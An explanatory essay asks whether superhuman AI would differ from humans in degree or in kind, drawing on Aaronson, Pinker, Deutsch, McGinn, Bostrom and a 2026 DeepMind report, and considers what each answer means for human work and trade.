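# Is the Gap Between Humans and Superhuman AI One of Degree or of Kind, and What Does It Mean for Human Work?

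## What does it mean to call the gap one of degree or one of kind?

Artificial intelligence (AI) already exceeds people at many mental tasks, and some researchers expect it to exceed them at nearly all. They disagree about what the gap would be like. Some picture AI as a person who thinks much faster, knows much more and exists in many copies. Such an AI would differ from people only in degree, because it would have more of what they already have, such as speed, memory or accuracy. Others picture a mind to which people would be as ants are to people. That mind would differ in kind, because it would have an ability that people lack and cannot gain by adding time, memory or effort. The distinction matters for human work because people hire, pay and bargain with slower colleagues, but not with ants.

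In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) imagined an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say but thinks a thousand times faster. Starting with the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it finds special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. After a year, it has done a thousand years of Einstein's thinking. Aaronson then added other geniuses, running at the same speed and in thousands of copies, and concluded that they would far outthink ordinary humans, somewhat as humans outthink chimpanzees, though not in exactly the same way.

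In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer presents imaginary memoirs by humans whose purpose in life is to serve ants. In one, the humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they set up farms to breed more. The ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards. Conitzer worries that a superhuman AI would have options like this, to which human concepts hardly apply. He also considers a milder possibility, that AI will understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still follow its decisions with effort and help, but Conitzer sees no good reason to be confident of this outcome.

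Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of mental work a person can. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, at nearly all mental tasks. The standard for superintelligence has become more demanding. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) compared it with the best individual minds. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares it with whole research fields. Under this standard, a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and take perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no AI would ever count as better than people.

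At the end of 2026, AI is much better than most people at mathematics and programming, and its abilities elsewhere are uneven. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has produced a proof about where the equations of fluid flow break down, translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security holes in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI.

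### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms a superhuman mind could take. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and improves when it gains members or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, but it need not be faster than people at the tasks they can do.

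Speed and numbers are not interchangeable. The notes give the example of looking up a fact on the internet. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. Quality is harder to define, since it is not obvious what ten times the quality would be. Bostrom explains it by analogy with the gap between other animals and humans, or between humans who have some particular mental capacity and humans who lack it. *Quality superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry by Pablo and Leo on an online forum, defines it as a mind at least as fast as a typical human one but "qualitatively much more intelligent", which only repeats the word in question. If human and superhuman thinking do differ in kind, the difference is in quality.

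The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, had drawn a similar distinction two decades earlier. He called fast thinking alone "weak superhumanity" and illustrated it with a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does, which gives him all the time he needs to find a way out. "Strong superhumanity" would take more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), another version of the essay, concedes in a parenthesis that cleverly rewiring the dog's mind first might change the result, so the limit is in how the mind is built.

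This is convincing about dogs, but it applies to people only if human minds have a similar limit. Believers in universality deny that they do. They claim that a human mind, given enough time and memory, could understand anything that can be understood.

Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence are good at different tasks, so they differ in what he calls direct reach. Their indirect reach is the same, because each could in time build the others. For example, a mind that is only faster than ours might use its extra time to design one that is better in quality. So even if the first superhuman systems differ from people only in degree, their successors might differ in kind.

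One advantage of AI fits neither picture. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy a digital mind exactly, including its memories. No amount of time or effort lets a person copy themselves this way, so by the definition above it is a difference of kind. But the copies need not have any thoughts that would puzzle a human.

### Is there one scale to be higher on?

Saying that AI is smarter than people, by whatever margin, seems to assume that both can be placed on a single scale. The writer Kevin Kelly denied that such a scale exists in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. If intelligence had a single dimension, he argued, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla, and nobody has evidence of such a ranking. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, and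 calculators beat everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expected engineers to build many kinds of minds that exceed people in some respect, but none that exceeds them in every respect, because every design sacrifices some abilities to gain others.

Kelly's conclusion does not follow from the variety of minds alone. Two minds could differ along a hundred dimensions with one ahead on all of them, and it would then be fair to call that one smarter. His argument therefore depends on trade-offs between dimensions, which limit only designs with similar resources. A system with vastly more hardware than a brain could sacrifice a good deal of performance on each dimension and still be ahead.

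The psychologist Steven Pinker, Aaronson's opponent in the 2022 debate, defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Whether a basketball tactic is intelligent, for example, depends on whether the player wants to win or throw the game. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the future holds only "better and better gadgets". He was also unimpressed by the accelerated Einstein, whose views on world government would have been no wiser if he had reached them in seconds. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster hardly helps. Pinker thought it helps to know where to look, which he attributed to the quality of the intelligence rather than its speed. Aaronson replied that his AI already had Einstein's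 gift for knowing where to look before anyone sped it up. Pinker meant his point as an argument against superintelligence, but it assumes the same distinction between speed and quality that Bostrom and Vinge rely on.

In a second round of the debate, which Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared "superintelligence" with "superpower". He argued that we can define a superpower as flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and would recognise Superman if we met him, but no single physiology underlies those abilities. Aaronson replied that he considers a concept coherent if we could recognise an instance of it. His example was a mind that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann's in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's. Whether anyone can build such a mind, he argued, is then an engineering question.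 He added that a nineteenth-century sceptic could have made the same objection about unlike abilities to the idea of a smartphone, which lets people talk to friends, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums.

Aaronson's position is the stronger one here, at least for questions about work, because employers can observe what an AI does without a theory of what intelligence is. But neither his test nor the statistics now available put people and AI on one scale. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 configurations of leading AI models on twelve benchmarks, or standard tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and in a three-factor analysis the largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the tests shared. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* likewise found a single component that captures about half the variance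 in its own collection of scores. A single number still leaves out some information, since Zhu could predict a model's score on a left-out test somewhat better from several factors than from one, though this advantage appeared only with linear methods.

These figures compare AI models with one another. Pinker had argued that IQ measures differences among humans within the range they occupy and gives little information about anything outside it. By the same reasoning, a common scale for AI models may not extend to people. Genewein and colleagues construct a universal scale by averaging a mind's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Every gap on that scale is one of degree by construction, so we can't use it to determine whether the minds being scored differ in kind.

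### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the gap a difference of kind could be making at least four claims. This section names each one to keep them distinct.

1. *Comprehension*: the AI has thoughts that no human could ever follow, even with unlimited time and aids.
2. *Reach*: the AI achieves results that no group of humans could achieve in any useful time.
3. *Dealing*: the AI and humans cannot exchange requests and promises.
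4. *Contribution*: a human adds nothing to what the AI produces.

Any of these claims can be true while the others are false. Suppose an AI does the work of an ordinary clerk and spends its idle hours on mathematics that no person could ever follow. The comprehension claim is true, but other clerks could do the AI's job, it takes instructions and meets deadlines, and a colleague who corrects its filing improves the result. One of Conitzer's memoirs describes a similar case, in which the humans study infectious disease in their free time but do no more for the ants than they did before.

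Aaronson's fast Einsteins exceed humans in reach but not in the other senses. No human team could match their output in a useful time. But a human could have had each of their thoughts, so a patient reader could follow them, and people can talk and make agreements with them as with anybody else. They also need people. In Aaronson's example, an AI Einstein proposes experiments and then waits what feels like an excruciatingly long time for human physicists to carry them out.

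People may be unable to bargain with an AI even when it is no more intelligent than they are. For example, an AI of average human ability could run a remote mine with no channel for messages in or out. Engineers could follow all the reasoning in its records, a human crew could run the mine equally well, and a mechanic who cleared a jammed conveyor would raise production. But nobody could bargain with the AI, because they couldn't send it requests and it couldn't send them promises.

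A difference of degree can be enough to leave people with nothing to contribute. An AI bookkeeper might work at a human pace, explain every entry, accept requests and never make a mistake. Its greater accuracy is plainly a difference of degree, but it makes a human checker unnecessary because there are no errors to correct.

Much of the disagreement about superintelligence arises because people have different claims in mind. DragonGod, a pseudonymous user of an online forum, expects AI to solve in reasonable time problems that would occupy human scientists for centuries, but doubts that it will solve any that humans would never solve. DragonGod thus accepts the claim about reach but questions the one about comprehension. Another participant replied that he could think of no practical purpose for which it matters whether an AI can think thoughts that humans never could. Genewein and colleagues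 define superintelligence by reach. They also consider defining it by contribution, so that an AI qualifies when it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They set this definition aside as a stricter standard, and warn that even if an AI met it, humans would still be needed to get results from the AI that humans find worthwhile.

Predictions about the economy depend mostly on whether humans and superhuman AI can make deals with each other and whether human help still adds anything. Parties who cannot make requests or promises cannot strike a bargain, and an employer has no reason to pay for help that adds nothing. Gaps in understanding or ability matter less because they do not prevent trade. Patients buy medicines whose chemistry they will never understand, and people usually buy things because the seller can do something they cannot.

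Opportunity cost is what someone gives up by using a resource for one purpose instead of its best alternative. For AI, that resource is compute, the computing resources available to run it. A party has a comparative advantage in producing something if it gives up less of other things to produce it than others do, even if it is worse at producing everything. So AI's reach, however great, does not by itself leave people without useful work. This argument assumes that the parties can trade with each other.

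Marginal product is the change in total output when one more worker or machine is added. It can be negative, as when an extra worker gets in the way. The contribution claim means that a human's marginal product alongside the AI is zero or less, though the same human might still produce something of value working separately. The labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than to the owners of capital. It can fall while wages rise if total income grows faster than pay, so a falling labour share does not by itself show that human work is losing its value.

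## Can people, given time and tools, understand anything a superintelligence can?

The main argument for universality comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing. His *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) addresses the worry that AGIs might become so good at thinking that people would be to them as insects are to people. He argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think whatever an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can equalise. If he is right, the comprehension claim is false, and no AI will have thoughts that people could never follow.

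### Hardware and software

On his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked David Deutsch why he expected AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch divided his answer into hardware and software. He said that brains can run any program a computer can, given enough time and memory, so the only limits of brain hardware are speed and memory. People can overcome both limits, because if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

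Deutsch also considered whether some abilities, such as love or mathematical insight, need specialised parts of the brain. He argued that any such part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemical concentrations. A device could compute which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust, so someone born without the part could use the device instead.

In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", who can explain anything that can be explained. He expects an AGI to be a universal explainer too. People and AGIs would then be able to understand the same things, however much they differed in speed.

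### What a universal machine proves about minds

The claim about hardware rests on a discovery in mathematics. In 1936, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a finite table of rules and an endless paper tape divided into squares. At each step the machine reads the symbol in one square. The table then determines which symbol it writes there, whether it moves left or right, and which internal state it enters next. A table for adding gives a machine that adds, and a table for sorting gives one that sorts. Turing proved that a single machine can do the work of all the others. If someone writes a coded description of any machine M on its tape, followed by an input x, this universal machine U produces the output that M would have produced:

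U(⟨M⟩, x) = M(x)

Turing modelled his machines on a person calculating with pencil and paper, and a patient person can carry out their rules by hand. So a person with unlimited paper and time can compute anything a computer can. This part of Deutsch's argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on how the brain works.

But even a very simple machine can be universal in this sense, with a table of only seven states and four symbols. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded by Joseph Walker, Deutsch remarked that even his washing machine contains a universal computer. He added that such a machine lacks knowledge. Someone could program it to speak any language, he said, but it comes with none built in, and the hard part is creating the knowledge that the program requires. Turing's theorem is about computing, and it does not establish the universality in dispute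 here, which is about understanding.

Deutsch has another argument from computation that is easy to confuse with this one. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he argues that the laws of physics imply a computer could emulate any physical object in as much detail as anyone likes. Since brains are physical objects, this is a good reason to think that AGI is possible, but it doesn't show that a brain can understand whatever runs on a computer.

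No real machine is strictly universal, even in Turing's sense, because none has an endless tape. A memory of n bits can be in at most 2ⁿ states, and some programs are too large for it. Deutsch accepts this. He told Walker that his computer only approximates a universal machine, because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down, but that their conversation was not running into those limits.

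Two leading AI researchers disagreed about this point in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said that human intelligence only seems general. He cited chess, which people play much worse than machines because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered that brains and AI models are approximate Turing machines, which can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Both can be right, because a person with enough paper could search the tree of moves as a machine does, but wouldn't live long enough to choose a move.

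Hassabis also mentions data, a condition missing from Deutsch's list of hardware limits. Pinker pointed out to Walker that much knowledge comes from experiments, which take time however fast anyone thinks, and Deutsch agreed. An AI that has run more experiments than people have will know things people could not work out by thinking harder, though they could still read the results.

### Why ants are not universal learners

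DragonGod, the forum user who doubted that AI will solve problems humans never would, argues from learning rather than hardware. In this account, evolution produced a universal learner somewhere between honeybees and humans, one that can learn anything any mind could learn. If an idea is too large for a person's working memory, a notebook or a laptop can hold the rest.

DragonGod compares this step to the one from a finite-state machine, which has a fixed amount of memory, to a Turing machine. A finite-state machine cannot check whether the brackets match in expressions of every length, because it might have to count higher than its memory allows. A Turing machine can, because it can always use more tape. No computer that anyone knows how to build can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. DragonGod thinks that minds, similarly, have no higher step to take, so a superintelligence might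 have faster recall and a larger working memory, but it would have no new skill comparable to language.

A common reply is that an ant's nervous system might also be a universal computer. DragonGod grants this but says that nobody can teach an ant to use it as one, whereas people can learn universal computation and even invented it. Deutsch makes a similar concession about apes. He told Patel that changing an ape's brain at the level of individual neurons could probably give it a fully human mind, though he thought this would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside deficient hardware.

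These concessions undermine the hardware half of the argument. If an ape's brain could run a human mind, and apes still cannot understand quantum mechanics, then capable hardware does not guarantee understanding. Likewise, people might have brains that could run a superintelligence's thoughts, given enough extra memory, and still be unable to have those thoughts. The argument then depends on whether human software is universal, which Turing's proofs do not address.

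As evidence, DragonGod says that nothing seems beyond the grasp of an intelligent, motivated person with enough time and resources. Another forum user asked what a human would observe if something were beyond our grasp. People can list ideas that apes fail to learn, but only because people already have those ideas. To test humans in the same way, a teacher would have to try to explain an idea that no human has, which only an AI ahead of people in some field could do.

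Even a mind that could produce new explanations for ever might never arrive at some that another mind finds easy. Notation for numbers, one of Deutsch's examples of universality outside computing, can have a similar limit. Some systems run out of symbols, while ten digits are enough to write any whole number. But a notation for whole numbers can't be used to write one half. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch allows that there could be several levels of universality, and only tentatively assumes that humans reached them all in one jump.

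### Is every person a universal explainer?

If people are universal explainers, any healthy adult should be able to learn quantum computing. Patel objected that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans were at the lowest level of the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey. Many people at this level managed simple tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip or finding the expiry date on a driving licence, but others did not, so Patel's claim that people at this level cannot do these things is too strong.

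Deutsch accepted that some people have brain damage severe enough to prevent them from learning such things, but he insisted that a difficulty affecting 24 per cent of a population must lie in software. His example was Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain able to learn it, but will never want it enough to go through the process. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never expected or wanted to speak. He thought that people who cannot read a driving licence are in effect members of a different culture, and would have to learn many of the literate culture's concepts as well as its skills.

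The comparison with languages is reasonable, but how common a limit is gives little evidence about whether it lies in the hardware. For example, the human ear prevents everyone from hearing a bat's highest calls. Patel also said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch replied that some unknown feature of the children might lead different parents to treat them alike. In the conversation with Walker, Pinker thought the evidence that genes affect psychological traits was too strong to dismiss. But he explained that heritability measures the sources of differences within a group and gives no information about any one person's intelligence.

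So heritability cannot settle what someone could learn from a thousand years of patient teaching. Hardly any other evidence could either, which is a problem for Deutsch. He can attribute each failure to a lack of interest or preparation, and nobody lives long enough for a test that could prove him wrong.

One of DragonGod's critics asked whether a person with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked about 80 and 90. Universality must begin at some threshold if it is all or nothing, but if it comes in degrees, a superintelligence might have more of it than the cleverest human. DragonGod could answer that there can be a sharp threshold and still be large differences above it. A calculator with a few fixed functions is not universal, while an old home computer and a modern supercomputer both are, apart from their finite memory, though the supercomputer is vastly faster. People might differ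 in the same way. But Deutsch concedes that some people are too impaired to learn to read a licence, and that people just above and just below that threshold differ little. Unless we can explain what changes there, it is hard to rule out another such threshold above the human range.

The same critic imagined a powerful being putting someone in a simulated world with eternal youth, unlimited resources and a computer containing everything humans have written. There is a way out, which a superintelligence would quickly notice. The prisoner may bring in other people, but nobody smarter than themselves. One forum user doubted they would ever find the exit themselves, so they planned to have as many children as possible and found a society. That might work, but the claim would then be about humanity rather than each person, and later generations may be more intelligent than the first.

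### Following the steps and understanding the result

Even someone who can carry out every step of a computation may not understand it. The astronomer Martin Rees (2014), in *We'll Never Hit Barriers To Scientific Understanding*, an essay against the belief stated in its title, argued that being computable is not the same as being "conceptually graspable". His example was the Mandelbrot set, a famously intricate shape. To find out whether a number c belongs to it, start with z at zero and repeatedly square z and add c:

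z → z² + c

The number −1 belongs to the set because the values alternate between −1 and 0 forever when c is −1, but 1 does not, because the values then grow without limit (1, 2, 5, 26 and so on). The full shape appears when c ranges over the complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. Anyone who can multiply can learn the rule, but Rees says nobody could visualise the shape from it.

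This is not much of an obstacle, since a computer can draw the shape for people to look at. Rees gives a better example in the same essay. Suppose a computer could solve the equations of quantum physics for every atom in a breaking wave. Its output would be correct but would not give scientists the explanation they want. They use concepts such as viscosity and turbulence to explain why waves break, and these concepts treat water as a continuous fluid and ignore its atoms. Someone has to find those concepts to understand the wave, and more calculation of the same kind will not produce them.

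With enough paper, a person could work through every step of a superintelligence's reasoning as a clerk might, with no idea what it was about. The weakest step in Deutsch's argument is the move from emulating a thought to thinking it. He can reply that he imagines people connecting new hardware to their own brains, so that its computations become part of their thinking.

That may well be possible, but the technology would have changed the person who understands, perhaps a great deal. That person might be unable to explain the idea to anyone who had not changed in the same way. A review of *The Beginning of Infinity* on Fourmilab goes further and counts "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among the tools with which humans might explain everything. By that standard, the apes from which humans evolved could explain quantum mechanics, because their descendants can. If such changes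 count as tools, the claim is only that people could understand a superintelligence by becoming one.

### Could some truths be closed to human minds?

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the opposing view precise in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* He called a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never allow it to grasp that property or theory. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and humans may grasp things that are closed to monkeys. McGinn saw no reason to expect that humans can grasp everything.

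McGinn imagined a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it perceives. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain anything that depends on atoms, though it might notice that such things needed explaining. McGinn believed that humans are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. He wrote that we could be like five-year-olds trying to understand relativity. The comparison is less discouraging than he intended, because some five-year-olds do come to understand relativity, once they have had time, teaching and a mature brain. Deutsch thinks that time and technology are all that anyone lacks.

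Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, explain McGinn's later reason for treating consciousness as a special case. He thought people understand things as simple elements that combine according to laws, and that conscious states cannot be built from parts of the brain in this way. Vlerick and Boudry object that he confuses being unable to produce a true theory with being unable to grasp it intuitively. Scientists might arrive at the correct theory of consciousness and still find it baffling.

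This is a good reply to McGinn, but it only partly supports Deutsch's claim that people can understand whatever an AGI understands. An AI might give people a true theory that passed every test, and they could use it for centuries without its ever making sense to them. The theory would be open to them in one sense, but they would not understand it, as Deutsch's claim requires.

Vlerick and Boudry also restrict cognitive closure to limits that come from the mind in question. Nobody can observe what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, but no other mind in our place could either, so this shared limit does not separate people from a superintelligence. The same is true of the inability to compute functions that no Turing machine can compute. Deutsch told Patel that if the laws of physics included such a function, physicists could not work out its values but could still write it down and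 study its properties.

Rees suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch answers that if the missing capacity is speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If it is anything else, he argues, Rees is claiming that the world cannot be explained, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

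The second part of this answer is mistaken. McGinn was sure that consciousness has a natural explanation, and doubted only that humans could reach it. Monkeys presumably cannot conceive of electrons, but that does not make electrons supernatural. Deutsch was more persuasive when he told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why, as mathematicians have done for undecidable propositions. Otherwise people could call anything they had not yet managed to do impossible.

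Rees has no such explanation. He points out that human brains evolved for life on the African savannah and have changed little since. But in *What are the limits of human understanding*, he also marvels that these brains can make sense of atoms and galaxies, which they did not evolve to understand. That success is some evidence for Deutsch, since a mind suited only to the savannah should have failed much sooner, but it does not show that the success will continue without limit.

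Universality therefore remains an open conjecture about human software. People can carry out any computation that an AI can, if they have enough time and paper, and nobody has yet identified an idea that they certainly cannot understand. Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns only what people could understand in principle, not how much time or effort it would take. Suppose a full plain-English explanation of a superintelligence's discovery ran to ten billion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 230 years to read it once, even if every sentence were perfectly clear.

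## Can a large enough difference of degree become a difference of kind?

Someone who would need 230 years to read an explanation differs from a faster reader only in degree, because they could finish it with enough time. But they won't live long enough to do so. A large enough difference of degree can therefore have the same practical effect as a difference of kind, at least for some tasks.

### More is different

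In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large collections of simple parts can behave in ways that nobody could predict from the behaviour of a few. For example, cooling water from 20°C to 1°C changes it very little, but cooling it a few degrees more turns it into solid ice, even though the molecules and the laws of physics stay the same. Three or four molecules cannot freeze in this way, because truly sharp transitions occur only in very large systems.

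Anderson's first example was ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base, turning the pyramid inside out, about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has seen it invert at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule made by a living organism, with about 40 atoms, never inverts. No new law takes effect as the molecules grow, but the rate falls until inversion no longer happens in any time that matters. The claim that AI will exceed people in reach has the same form.

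Anderson's "More Is Different" ends with a joke in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway replies that they have more money. Both can be right. If a town can afford only nine-tenths of a bridge, its people still can't cross the river, but slightly more money would let them. Anderson doubted, though, that physics offers a useful parallel for complex biological and cultural systems. Whether quantity matters this much for minds depends on whether mental work has similar thresholds.

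### Errors, memory and copies

A long task has such a threshold if one mistake is enough to ruin it. If a worker fails each step with probability p, independently of the other steps, the chance of completing n steps without a failure is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A worker who fails 1% of steps finishes a 500-step task less than 1% of the time, while one who fails 0.01% finishes it about 95% of the time. An employer would call the first worker incapable of the job and the second dependable, although they differ only in accuracy.

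People can often overcome this by checking each other's work. If a colleague catches 99 of every 100 mistakes in time to fix them, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.01%, and the pair finish the task as often as the more accurate worker does alone. This is how fallible people build airliners. But checking takes extra labour, and it fails when nobody can recognise a mistake until the end.

Errors limit AI too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compared task lengths estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes four times out of five, the estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam attributes this to real work being messier than benchmarks. That fits the arithmetic above if messier work creates more chances for error, though other differences between tests and real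 work could contribute.

Working memory, the amount a mind can keep in view at once, may create another threshold. Suppose a design has 10,000 parts and any two might conflict, which makes about 50 million pairs to check. A notebook can hold a description of every part, but someone still has to bring each pair to mind. At a minute per pair, one person working without sleep would need about 95 years. A system that could hold all the parts in working memory could compare them far sooner. People reduce the burden by grouping parts into larger units, as an engineer thinks about a pump rather than its screws. This works well when parts mostly affect others in the same group, but badly when a part can affect something in another group, such as a screw in the pump that can disable the radio.

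Nobody can master every profession, because each takes years to learn. A group of people can cover them all, but the surgeon still has to ask the chemist about chemistry. Copies of an AI could study different subjects and pool what they learn. Genewein and colleagues point out that identical copies can even exchange the raw adjustments that learning makes to their internal settings. One system might then hold every specialism at once. A thousand specialisms make almost 500,000 pairs of fields that might have useful connections, and few people have mastered even one pair.

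Their *From AGI to ASI* lists six advantages of digital minds that grow with computing power. Some are differences of degree, while others are differences of kind:

| Advantage of AI | What people can do instead | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Takes in several books in seconds | Read for longer, or divide up the reading | Degree |
| Thinks faster | Think for longer, or add people | Degree |
| Has a larger working memory | Use notes and computers | Degree |
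| Can move to better hardware | Nothing comparable | Kind |
| Can make exact copies, memories included | Train a successor, who starts without the memories | Kind |
| Shares what each copy learns | Teach and write, slowly and with losses | Some of each |

More capacity may also have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues describe Neil Lawrence's argument that people form compact, abstract models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information. A machine that can take in and pass on far more might never need such models, and so might not develop them. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing seems to give AI at least some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

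### A smooth scale with jumps on it

The universal scale of intelligence that Genewein and colleagues use, the Legg-Hutter score, has no steps in it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who devised it, are both among the report's authors. For a mind π, the score is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every computable task μ. V is how well the mind does at the task, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so each extra bit halves the task's weight. At the top of the scale is AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but for the crudest ones, the computing power needed for each equal gain in score grows rapidly.

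A continuous scale is compatible with sudden changes in what an AI can do, because an average can rise smoothly even if each item in it changes abruptly. A student who learns one fact a day gets steadily better marks on a thousand-question exam, yet each answer goes from wrong to right overnight. Genewein and colleagues themselves expect real systems to have jagged profiles, far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others.

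Quantity alone might also meet their standard for superintelligence. Thirty thousand experts would do 300,000 years of work in the ten years the standard allows them. About 300,000 copies of a human-level AI could do as much in a year at human speed, and so could 3,000 copies running at a hundred times human speed.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient programs increase the effective compute for AI at least tenfold each year. If this continued for a decade, someone who can run one copy of an AI today could then run ten billion. They find it hard to deny that billions of fast human-level copies would amount to a step change, even if no single copy were cleverer than a person.

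Labour on this scale helps only if the copies can divide the work. Human teams benefit from having members who know different things, but it is unclear whether nearly identical copies can benefit this way. Genewein and colleagues say that today's groups of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. If each step of a project depends on the one before, extra copies would mostly be idle, and the project would speed up only if each copy worked faster.

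### When more computing buys little

DragonGod, the forum user who thinks that people are already universal learners, doubts that even enormous increases in computing would achieve much. Planning often means searching through possible sequences of choices, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. In a game with 35 options per move, as in a typical chess position, looking d moves ahead means considering 35ᵈ sequences. Looking two moves further multiplies the work by 1,225, so a thousandfold increase in computing adds only about two moves, and a ten-billionfold increase adds only six or seven.

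Forecasting can have the same problem. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days.

The arithmetic is correct but applies only to blind search. Genewein and colleagues agree that blind search fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess, and say that progress comes from searching more efficiently. A chess program can abandon a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that refutes it. If the program considers moves in the best possible order, this roughly doubles how far ahead it can look. It can also estimate how good a position is without playing the game out.

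Sometimes a better method removes the exponential growth. In *Galactus the Devourer* (2026), Ben Recht recalls a problem that Jack Edmonds solved in 1965, equivalent to pairing up as many people as possible when only some pairs are acceptable. If every pair is acceptable, forty people can pair up in about 3 × 10²³ ways, which is too many to list. Edmonds found a method in which the number of steps grows only as a power of the number of people, and a computer can now solve the problem for thousands of them.

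More often, a better method saves a huge amount of work, but the work still grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. Claude had already found programmers' mistakes in cryptographic software, but Anthropic reported that it could now find flaws in the mathematics. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack cut the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Computing power per dollar has grown by about half each year, and at that rate cheaper hardware would take about 44 years to give the same saving. But the estimate for the larger HAWK-512 fell only from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸. A machine performing a billion billion operations a second would still need about ten million years to recover a key.

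Even problems believed to need exponential time may not need it. The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether n statements can be assigned true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the statements. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for 100 statements. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every method needs exponential time in the worst case. AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic disproved this in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that in OpenAI's method the exponent grows like n log log n / √(log n), slightly more slowly than n.

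This discovery has no practical use yet. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could write such a problem down.

A better method can avoid exponential search if the problem has structure to exploit or doesn't require the best possible answer. Many practical problems meet one of these conditions, since their typical cases are much easier than their worst ones. Guessing a long random password meets neither, because each wrong guess rules out only itself and a nearly correct guess is useless. A superintelligence would do little better at this than a person with the same computer.

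DragonGod underestimates the effect of quantity in one respect. People find better methods through research, and an AI with far more thinking time can do more of it. Extra computing that extends a blind search by only two moves might achieve much more if an AI used it to look for a better way to search.

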